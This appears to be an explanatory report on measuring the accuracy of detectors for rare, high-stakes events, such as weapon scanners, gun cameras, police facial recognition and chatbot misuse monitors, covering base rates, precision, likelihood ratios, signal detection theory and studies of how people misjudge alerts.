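# Evaluating High-Stakes AI Detectors for Extremely Rare Events

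## What a rare-event detector is and how its errors are counted

A rare-event detector is an automated system that screens large numbers of people, images, sounds or messages for something that almost never occurs, and alerts staff when it may have occurred. The event might be a person carrying a gun into a school, a gunshot on a city street or a chatbot user planning an attack. A missed gun can lead to deaths, and a false alarm can send armed police to confront someone who has done nothing. Schools, police forces and technology companies now run such detectors. In all these settings, harmless cases outnumber events by thousands or even millions to one, so a detector that misjudges only a tiny share of the harmless cases can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert.

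### From score to alert

Most of these systems work in two steps. A model turns each case into a score, a number that rises the more the case resembles the event. The system then compares the score with a threshold and raises an alert if the score is above it. The main types differ in what they score:

- Weapon scanners at entrances typically measure how the objects on a person disturb an electromagnetic field, and score how closely the disturbance resembles that of a weapon.
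- Gun-detecting cameras search video for the shape of a gun, which is often tiny in the picture, poorly lit and similar to other objects, as *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) points out.
- Gunshot sensors are networks of microphones whose software scores loud bangs as gunfire or as something else, such as fireworks, and estimates where they came from.
- Face watchlists compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of people the police are looking for, and score the similarity.
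- Abuse-image classifiers score uploaded pictures for the likelihood that they show the sexual abuse of a child.
- Monitors of chatbot misuse score messages or whole conversations for signs such as planned violence.

Face watchlists make the best illustrations because police forces publish counts from their deployments. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, similarity scores run from 0 to 1, and some British police systems disregard anything below 0.6. That threshold is a choice, and raising it reduces false alarms but adds misses. Engineers plot this trade-off as a ROC curve.

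An alert normally goes to a person, who decides what to do about it. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) describes camera systems in which a server searches video frames for guns and alerts whoever is on duty by email, text message or phone call. It therefore matters whether a published error rate covers the software alone or the software together with the person who checks its alerts, because the two rates can be very different.

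### Four outcomes and four rates

Each case either contains the event or does not, and the detector either alerts or stays silent. That leaves four possible outcomes. An alert on a real event is a hit, and silence on a real event is a miss. An alert on a harmless case is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless case is a correct silence. (Statisticians call them true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.)

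Suppose one million people walk through weapon scanners and 10 of them carry a weapon. The scanners alert on 90% of the people with weapons and on 1% of everyone else.

| | Carrying a weapon (10 people) | Not carrying (999,990 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | about 10,000 false alarms |
| No alert | 1 miss | about 989,990 correct silences |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the event is present: 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%.
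- The detection rate is the share of real events that set off an alert: 9 in 10, or 90%. Other names for it are sensitivity, recall and true positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert: about 10,000 in 999,990, or 1%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real events: 9 in about 10,009, or 0.09%.

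A guard who responds to one of these alerts therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of finding a weapon, even though the scanner catches nine weapons in ten and leaves 99% of unarmed people alone. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

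With the scanner's numbers, the numerator is 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. The denominator is 0.000009 plus the false-alarm term, 0.99999 × 0.01, which comes to about 0.01. When the event is rare, the false-alarm term makes up almost all of the denominator, so precision falls roughly in proportion to the base rate.

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a milder example, a blood test that never misses a disease affecting one person in 1,000 but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Weapons in the scanner example are a hundred times rarer than that disease, and the scanner's precision is about a hundred times lower than the blood test's.

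The same article describes a real deployment with similar numbers. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police scanned about 170,000 faces and received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. That works out to a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, close to the imaginary scanner's. The other 173 alerts were correct, so precision was 7%. There was about one correct alert for every thousand faces, similar to the rate of the disease.

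Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, obscures these errors. The scanner is about 99% accurate, but one that never alerts would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 10 people in a million. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, makes a similar point about forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which are high in quality but of little value. In the UK Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), one entry for the port of Holyhead shows 2,038 faces, no alerts and an "incorrect alert rate" of 0. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist came through, but a system that could not recognise anyone would have produced the same entry.

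A detector with low precision can still be useful. CAWCR notes that when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be right to predict it too often. Most people tolerate false fire alarms for the same reason. How much low precision matters depends on the burden each false alarm imposes. If checking one person takes a minute, the scanner's alerts require about 167 hours of searching, or 18.5 hours for each weapon found. Sending armed officers to each alert would be a far greater burden.

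### What counts as one case

In the scanner example, the unit counted is a person. Other detectors have several possible units, and the choice changes every rate. For example, *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) distinguishes tasks that look for events in single pixels, single frames and short clips.

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 2,160,000 frames a day. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless frame in 100,000 has a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower than the scanner's, but it would still raise about 22 false alarms a day on this camera. A school with 50 such cameras would get more than a thousand a day. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) likewise argues that reporting every flagged frame of continuous video makes an otherwise accurate detector unusable.

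Designers therefore combine frames before alerting anyone. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) required a pistol to be detected in five successive frames before raising an alarm. In a test on 30 scenes with a clearly visible pistol, the detector failed in three, a detection rate of 90% per scene. The rate per frame could have been much lower. At 25 frames per second, a gun in view for ten seconds appears in 250 frames, and a detector that recognises it in only 50 consecutive frames has a detection rate of 20% per frame and 100% per scene. The test could not measure a false-alarm rate per scene because every scene contained a pistol.

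Longer units can make a detector look better than it is in less obvious ways. If the million people are spread over 1,000 scanner-days (one scanner working for one day), with 1,000 people a day and the ten carriers on ten different days, each day brings about ten false alarms. If those fall at random, almost every day has at least one.

| | Counted per person | Counted per scanner-day |
|---|---|---|
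| Base rate | 0.001% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | nearly 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | nearly 100% |
| Precision | 0.09% | 1% |

The scanner is the same, but precision is eleven times higher and the missed weapon is no longer counted as a miss. A different person set off an alert on the day the scanner missed the weapon, so that day counts as a detection. A rate per camera-day has the same weakness unless the evaluator checks that the event triggered the alert.

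A chatbot monitor's errors can be counted per message, per conversation or per user. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors are independent of each other, it will flag about 4% of harmless 40-message conversations. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist may set off many alerts while most users never set off any, and then the rate per conversation or per user is lower than this calculation suggests. Tests of detectors for hijacked AI agents also have to choose a unit, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts each whole run of an agent as one case.

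Police forces also use different units. Essex Police counted 383,356 "match attempts", with 61 alerts and one error, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. Other forces count faces, or people walking past. One person who passes a camera three times may be counted as three faces, so small differences between forces' published rates mean little.

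### Two quantities called "false alarm rate"

Even when the unit is clear, "false alarm rate" has two meanings. It can mean the share of harmless cases that set off an alert, as defined above, or the share of alerts that are false, which is 100% minus precision. In the scanner example, the first is 1% and the second is 99.91%.

A five-month police trial that ended in October 2026 shows how different two error rates can be for the same detector. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. It puts the incorrect alerts at 0.00065%, which is 9 divided by the number of faces scanned and describes the risk to a passer-by. Dividing the same 9 errors by the number of alerts gives 3.1%, which describes how much an officer should trust an alert.

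News reports on London's Metropolitan Police use almost the same name for both quantities. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's "false alert rate" as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The local news site South East Londoner reports that the "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which can only be a share of alerts. POST's figures for 2024–25 are 10 false alerts out of 2,077, or 0.5%.

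Meteorologists have struggled with this for decades. *False alarms and close calls* gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about three warnings in four were false. A later correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), said the term should have been "ratio". It also surveyed 26 articles in the field's journals that used these terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It advised writers to state how they calculated the number. Japan's weather agency divides by the number of forecast events, but mentions that some forecasters divide by the total number of cases instead (JMA, 2019). The Western Australian percentage is strictly of this last type, since it divides by all faces and not only by those of people absent from the list. With rare events, the difference between the two denominators is negligible,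 such as 1,000,000 people instead of 999,990.

A reader can tell which quantity a source means by finding the denominator, and can calculate both quantities from three counts (cases screened, alerts and false alerts). If a source reports a rate for a period without any alerts, the rate can't be a share of alerts, because a share of zero is undefined. The Home Office's 0 for Holyhead, for example, makes sense only as a share of faces. The safest usage is to keep "false-alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases that trigger alerts, and to write out "the share of alerts that are false" for the other quantity.

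Two British deployments show why a reader needs both. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, also with one false alert, but that officers made 173 arrests. The false-alarm rates are nearly identical, at 0.0003% and 0.0002%. Yet every alert at the stations was false, while in Croydon, if each arrest followed an alert, fewer than one in 170 was. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the station trial ended with over 500,000 faces scanned,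 still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The likeliest explanation is that hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the station cameras, but a system that missed everyone on the watchlist would have produced the same results.

### Which evidence can measure which rate

All records of alerts have that ambiguity. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is more detailed than most. For 12 December 2025 in Manchester city centre, it lists 40,766 faces and 15 alerts: 13 confirmed as true, two classed as true but unconfirmed, and none false. A reader can use these figures to calculate the false-alarm rate and the precision, which is 87% if the unconfirmed alerts are counted as false and 100% otherwise. The register doesn't count people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows who they were. A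 reader therefore can't calculate the detection rate from the register, or from any audit of alerts, and can only set a minimum for the base rate.

Evaluators need to know where the events are to measure a detection rate. Benchmark tests use recordings that people have already labelled, and covert tests send in people with weapons or other test items. A benchmark with enough harmless cases also gives a false-alarm rate, but this rate depends on how many of them are hard negatives, meaning harmless cases that closely resemble the event. In both kinds of test the organisers decide how many events to include, so the precision they observe does not apply at a real entrance, and evaluators have to recalculate it with the base rate there. The detection and false-alarm rates may also change. POST cites a finding that the error rate of live facial recognition rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing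 environment.

Case reports show that a particular error happened and often how, but they don't give an error rate without a count of the cases screened. Trials in live use can measure precision and the daily number of alerts. They can measure the detection rate only if the organisers plant test events or search people whom the detector let through, and when events are rare, such searches find very little. In the scanner example, guards who searched 10,000 people chosen at random from those who set off no alert would have about a 1% chance of finding the one weapon the scanner missed.

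## What probability and signal detection theory imply

The scanner in the earlier example finds nine in ten weapons, but fewer than one in a thousand of its alerts are correct. Probability theory gives the exact performance a scanner would need for most of its alerts to be correct. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell a signal from noise, then shows how many weapons a scanner has to miss to reach that performance.

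### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. With 10 weapons among a million people, the odds that a randomly chosen person carries one are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability of an event once the detector has raised an alert:

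P(event given alert) = P(alert given event) × P(event) ÷ P(alert)

The probability that the case is harmless has the same form, with "no event" in place of "event". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(alert) and leaves a simpler rule:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The scanner's is 90% ÷ 1% = 90, so an alert multiplies the odds by 90, from 1:100,000 to 90:100,000. That is about 1:1,111, or a precision of 0.09%, as before.

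At a given base rate, precision therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio. A scanner that detected 9% of weapons and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other people would have the same ratio and precision as the original, although it would miss 91% of weapons. Cutting the original scanner's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the ratio from 90 to 900, whereas raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would raise the ratio only to 100.

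### The ratio that a precision target requires

Turning the rule around gives the likelihood ratio that a detector needs for a precision of at least a when the base rate is p:

likelihood ratio ≥ [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

| Base rate | Ratio for 10% precision | Ratio for 50% precision | Ratio for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6 | 32 | 291 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
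| 0.001% (the scanner) | about 11,000 | about 100,000 | about 900,000 |

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, points out that it applies to every kind of classifier, from a simple points score to a neural network or a human judge. The paper examines the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant released before trial will commit a violent offence. In most places, police re-arrest 2–5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. If the rate is 3%, a "high risk" flag is right half the time only when it is about 32 times as common among defendants who are re-arrested for a violent felony as among those who are not. Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at roughly 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4, only 11% of flags would be right, and courts would have to detain nine people to prevent one violent offence.

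The gap is wide, but the range of 2 to 6 rests on limited data. Pollanen calculated only one ratio directly, for the commercial tool COMPAS, using the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The tool flagged 39.6% of those who reoffended violently and 9.2% of the rest, which gives a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). For the other tools, Pollanen infers the ratio from published AUCs, but an AUC does not determine the ratio at any particular threshold. The base rate is also uncertain. Judges detain the defendants who seem most dangerous, so the re-arrest rate among those they release may understate the rate for defendants as a whole. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate to 6% would only reduce the required ratio to about 16.

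A detector's likelihood ratio also depends on the people it screens. Pollanen models two groups that offend at the same 3% rate, but police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members have more arrests and other risk factors on record. The same tool has a false-alarm rate of 1.1% and a precision of 64% in the less policed group, compared with 14.8% and 11% in the more heavily policed one. The size of the gap depends on parameters that Pollanen chose, but the same thing can happen to any detector. If laptops can trigger a weapons scanner, for example, its likelihood ratio will be lower at a school where every pupil carries a laptop than at a football ground.

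### Why recalibrating the scores cannot help

A detector's scores can be badly misleading if read as probabilities. Someone who scores 0.8 on a weapon scanner might have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of carrying a weapon. Developers can correct this by recalibrating, which means rescaling the scores to match how often events occur. In this case, they would replace 0.8 with 0.0005.

The rescaled score is a better estimate, but everyone who used to score above 0.8 now scores above 0.0005. A threshold of 0.0005 therefore flags exactly the same people as the old threshold of 0.8, so the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and their ratio stay the same. Pollanen proves this for any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order. Some methods give a whole range of scores a single new value, which removes some possible thresholds but doesn't create any better ones.

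To do better, a detector has to rank events higher relative to harmless cases, which requires new information, such as another sensor or a look inside the bag. The likelihood ratios of two checks multiply if their errors are independent. Recalibration is still useful for setting a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors, because that requires scores that are accurate probabilities.

### Two overlapping score distributions

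Without new information, usually the only way to raise the likelihood ratio is to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more events. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century, describes this tradeoff. In its simplest version, the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of events form a second bell curve with the same width and a higher mean. The distance between the two means, called d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the detector separates events from harmless cases.

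The threshold, or criterion in the theory's vocabulary, is a vertical line through both curves. The part of the event curve to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the part of the harmless curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. If c is the position of the criterion, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

detection rate = Φ(d' − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

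Moving the criterion across its range traces the ROC curve. A larger d' gives a higher curve, while the criterion only picks a point on it. The area under the curve is Φ(d' ÷ √2), which is 0.5 for a detector that can't distinguish the two kinds of case.

The original scanner, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, has a d' of about 3.6 and an AUC of 0.995. The next table keeps the million people and 10 weapons but uses a slightly weaker detector, with a d' of 3 and an AUC of 0.98. This detector is still far better than the violence-prediction tools, for which Pollanen cites a median AUC of 0.68.

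| Criterion (c) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Weapons found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 7.5 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 4.29 | 9 in a million | 10% | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 5.08 | 0.19 in a million | 1.9% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 50% |

A scanner that found 90% of the weapons would have 50% precision if it produced nine hits and nine false alarms per million people. This would take a d' of about 5.6 and an AUC of 0.99996. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector in the table finds only one weapon in ten, so its precision is 10%. To reach 50% precision, it needs a criterion so strict that it finds one weapon and raises one false alarm in about every five million people.

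Under the same model, a court tool with an AUC of 0.70 could reach a likelihood ratio of 32 only with a criterion so strict that it flagged about 2 in every 100,000 of the people who would go on to offend.

These figures rely on the assumption of two equal bell curves, and they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where evaluators have the least data. Hard negatives, such as an umbrella held like a rifle, can give the scores for harmless cases a longer tail than a bell curve has, so the false-alarm rate falls more slowly as the threshold rises. Scores for events can also vary more than scores for harmless cases. A rifle in plain view may score far above a small pistol under a coat, and a strict threshold would still catch the rifle.

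### Setting the threshold by cost

An operator doesn't have to aim for 50% precision, and the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let q be the probability that a particular case is an event. An alert on a harmless case does harm C_false, so the expected cost of alerting is (1 − q) × C_false. Silence about an event does harm C_miss, so the expected cost of silence is q × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when:

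q > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the detector should alert when an event is more likely than not. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should alert at any probability above 0.1%. The rule assigns zero loss to hits and correct silences, so C_miss should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, gives the matching formula for the average loss per case:

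loss = p × C_miss × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − p) × C_false × false-alarm rate

Suppose that missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and count harm in units of one false alarm. With no scanner, ten missed weapons do 10,000 units of harm. The original scanner misses one weapon and raises 10,000 false alarms, which total 11,000 units, so using it is worse than having no scanner. In the bell-curve model, raising its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.1% reduces its detection rate to 70%. It then misses three weapons and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The total falls to about 4,000 units, so raising the threshold is enough to bring the harm well below that of having no scanner.

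Precision alone would not have revealed this, because it averages over all alerts, including those for people who score far above the threshold and are much more likely than the average flagged person to have a weapon. In the model, someone who just crosses the original threshold has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of carrying a weapon, compared with 1 in 1,100 for flagged people overall. Flagging such borderline people makes sense only if a miss is at least 15,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

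### AUC, precision-recall curves and fixed false-alarm rates

Evaluators often sum up a detector with its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. When harmless cases are very numerous, many of them can score higher than a real event even if the AUC is high. At an AUC of 0.98, in a crowd with a million harmless people, an average of about 20,000 of them would score higher than a randomly chosen weapon carrier.

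Nearly all of the area under the curve also comes from false-alarm rates that no operator could accept. The part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates below 9 in a million is only 0.000009 wide, so a detector's performance there can change its AUC by no more than 0.000009. AUC can therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order. For example, a second detector whose event scores have the same mean as those of the detector with a d' of 3, but 1.5 times the standard deviation, has a lower AUC (0.95 against 0.98). But at a false-alarm rate of 9 in a million, it finds about 20% of weapons, twice as many as the first.

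Pollanen and Nikolopoulos both criticise AUC for rare events, but they disagree about how it changes as events become rarer. Pollanen notes that AUC stays the same while precision falls sharply. Nikolopoulos reports that AUC rises towards 1, ranging from 0.879 to 0.999 in one set of simulations. Pollanen is mathematically right, because the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common the events are. If AUC did rise in the simulations, the simulated events had probably also become easier to distinguish from harmless cases.

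A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate at each threshold. It shows how far staff could trust an alert, but only at the base rate of the test data. In a test where half the people carried weapons, the original scanner would have a precision of 99%. The odds formula recalculates the curve for a realistic base rate.

The F1-score, a common single-number alternative, averages precision and the detection rate. In Nikolopoulos's simulations, the threshold with the best F1-score rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as events went from one in a hundred to one in a million. The threshold should rise as events become rarer when the harm from each miss and each false alarm is fixed and the scores have not been recalibrated, although Nikolopoulos treats the rise as a defect. A better objection to the F1-score is that it fixes the balance between misses and false alarms without anyone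 deciding how bad each is.

For rare events, the most informative of these measures is usually the detection rate at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. A result such as "finds 10% of weapons at 9 false alarms per million people" describes both the misses and the work false alarms create, and it doesn't change with the base rate. Someone has to choose the false-alarm rate, ideally by weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, and evaluators need a very large number of harmless cases to measure a rate that low.

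### Psychological tests, network intrusions and spies

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) examined how base rates affect the usefulness of tests that clinicians used to classify patients and predict how they would fare. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues confusing the share of patients with a condition who show a sign with the share of people showing the sign who have the condition. They proposed that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that studies of tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could not check whether a test met this standard.

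Their standard counts every error equally, which makes it very demanding for rare events. By that standard, the scanner, with its 10,001 errors, does worse than one that never alerts. A detector can do better than never alerting only if more than half of its alerts are correct. The cost rule gives the same result when C_false equals C_miss, but hardly anyone thinks that searching an unarmed person is as bad as letting a gun into a school.

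*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes a similar calculation for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The imagined network has a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Each day there are a million log records and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 cases a day, of which two are intrusions.

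| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson concluded that such software needs a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000. In published tests at the time, several systems had rates ten to a thousand times higher, although the best came close to the requirement. The limit is based on Axelsson's expectation that a security officer would start ignoring the software if more than about half of its alerts were false, even with time to check them all. The evidence came from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Axelsson also described the base rate as subjective, and wrote that proving detectors could not meet the requirement would take as much work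 as proving that they could.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did the calculation for lie-detector tests of 10,000 hypothetical government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a polygraph with an "accuracy index" (another name for the AUC) of 0.90 and reported results at two thresholds, from which the precision and likelihood ratio can be calculated.

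| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |

With the stricter threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. The Council called the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable and advised agencies not to rely on the polygraph for screening employees.

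Its assumptions favoured the polygraph. In 52 sets of laboratory results, the National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86, with the middle half between 0.81 and 0.91. It thought these figures probably overstated accuracy in real investigations, and that accuracy in screening would be lower still. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same study, compares tests set to catch half of the people who pose a major security risk. For each correct alarm, a test with an index of 0.80 raises about three times as many false alarms as a test with an index of 0.90, and a test with an index of 0.70 raises about six times as many.

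The Council did see some value in polygraph screening, because people who believe in the test may confess or be deterred from spying. It also noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but those tests are either far more accurate than the polygraph or followed by a better test for people who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, so the Council said that a failed polygraph should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against an employee.

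### Does low precision make a detector useless?

A detector can be useful even if nearly all its alerts are false. Suppose a household's smoke alarm sounds 200 times over burnt toast for every real fire. Its precision is 0.5%, the same as the polygraph's at the looser threshold. The household would still be right to keep it, because checking the kitchen takes a minute and a missed fire can kill. False alarms would take up a little over three hours for each fire the household discovers.

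The polygraph's false alarms are far more harmful than the smoke alarm's, since each one puts a loyal employee under suspicion of spying and starts an investigation. The court tools have a precision of about 11% in Pollanen's calculation, more than twenty times that of the smoke alarm, but their false alarms can put people in jail. Legal standards of proof reflect such harms. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" to detain a defendant as dangerous, and federal judges in a survey that Pollanen cites put that standard at a probability of about 75%. If the threshold is set to minimize expected harm, 75% means that detaining a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent offence.

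The smoke-alarm reply therefore refutes the claim that low precision always makes a detector useless, but it doesn't show that every detector is worth using. A one-minute bag check after each alarm is close to the smoke-alarm case, whereas an armed response could do more harm than the scanner prevents. Suppose that one armed stop in 10,000 ended with police shooting an innocent person, and that one weapon carrier in 100 would have attacked someone. On average, the scanner's 10,000 false alarms would then lead to one shooting, and the nine weapons it found would prevent 0.09 attacks, a ratio of about 11 police shootings to each attack prevented.

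The reply also assumes that people keep responding to alarms, but a household that takes the battery out of its smoke alarm gets no protection. The cost rule also leaves out fairness, because it adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. A smoke alarm's false alarms disturb the same family it protects, whereas a scanner's may fall mostly on a small group whose belongings happen to resemble weapons.

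Nikolopoulos defends low-precision detectors differently, arguing that in many high-stakes settings the loss from missing an event rises as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ p. The larger loss per miss then offsets the smaller number of events, so the best threshold hardly changes however rare the event is. Nikolopoulos's examples are financial crises, defaults on loans that seemed safe, and engineering failures whose losses are out of proportion to their frequency.

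A gun in a school is about as dangerous whether one visitor in 100,000 carries one or one in a million. If weapons became ten times rarer, the scanner would still raise about 10,000 false alarms per million people but would find 0.9 weapons instead of nine. To justify the same threshold, each missed weapon would have to do ten times as much harm. Some rare disasters are plausibly worse than common ones, partly because nobody has prepared for them, but that mostly compares different kinds of event, such as a banking crisis and a single unpaid loan. Nikolopoulos gives no data showing that the harm from a missed event rises in proportion to its rarity. The study's test on real data used consumer loans and examined how stable the thresholds were, but didn't measure the cost of a missed default.

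The assumption has large practical effects, because Nikolopoulos builds it into a proposed measure of performance:

score = detection rate ÷ (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of false alarms, and the base rate does not appear. With α at 0.5, a scanner that finds 90% of weapons and raises 10,000 false alarms per million people scores 1.782. One that finds 89% and raises 10 false alarms per million scores slightly lower, at 1.780.

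## Experiments on how people judge alerts and search for rare targets

People buy detectors, read their alerts and search whatever the detectors flag. Psychologists have studied the judgements this requires since the 1970s, first by asking people questions about probability and later by having them do simulated searches for weapons and tumours.

### Base-rate neglect

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed participants short descriptions of people and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should have been more than five times as high in the second group, but the average answers were about 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. Participants used the proportions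 correctly when they had no description, but answered 50% in both groups when the description gave no clues about the person's job.

Their cab problem is closer to reading an alert. A taxi causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the taxi as Blue, and tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. The witness works like a detector with a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 20% = 4, so the odds of Blue rise from 15:85 to 60:85, a probability of 41%. When asked for this probability, people most often answered 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate.

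Casscells and colleagues put a similar question to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. They asked how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test never misses the disease, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and one of them will be ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 answered 95%. The wording may explain some of those answers. The question gave no detection rate, and anyone who took "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are false would have been right to answer 95%.

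### Whole-number frequencies

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the difficulty comes from percentages. They rewrote such problems in natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from a single population. Written this way, the weapon scanner's problem would read, "Of every million people, 10 carry a weapon. The scanner alerts on 9 of them and on 10,000 of the others. How many of the people who set off an alert carry a weapon?" The answer is 9 in 10,009, and the only arithmetic needed is adding 9 and 10,000.

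Stating problems as counts, or natural frequencies, raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 48%, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* found a similar gain across 880 answers, as did *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* across 19 tasks. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report that a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found much lower success rates both with and without counts. The least favourable results come from *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, where about five people in six failed across three studies that used only natural frequencies.

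| Evidence | Correct with percentages or probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) | 22% | 48% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| 19 tasks | 17% | 39% |
| McDowell and Jacobs (meta-analysis) | 4% | 24% |
| Three problem-domain studies | not tested | 14–17% |

Researchers agree that counts help but disagree about why and by how much. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation, that people used counts long before anyone invented probabilities. A simpler explanation is that counts leave less arithmetic to do and make it obvious which group is part of which. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* emphasises the latter.

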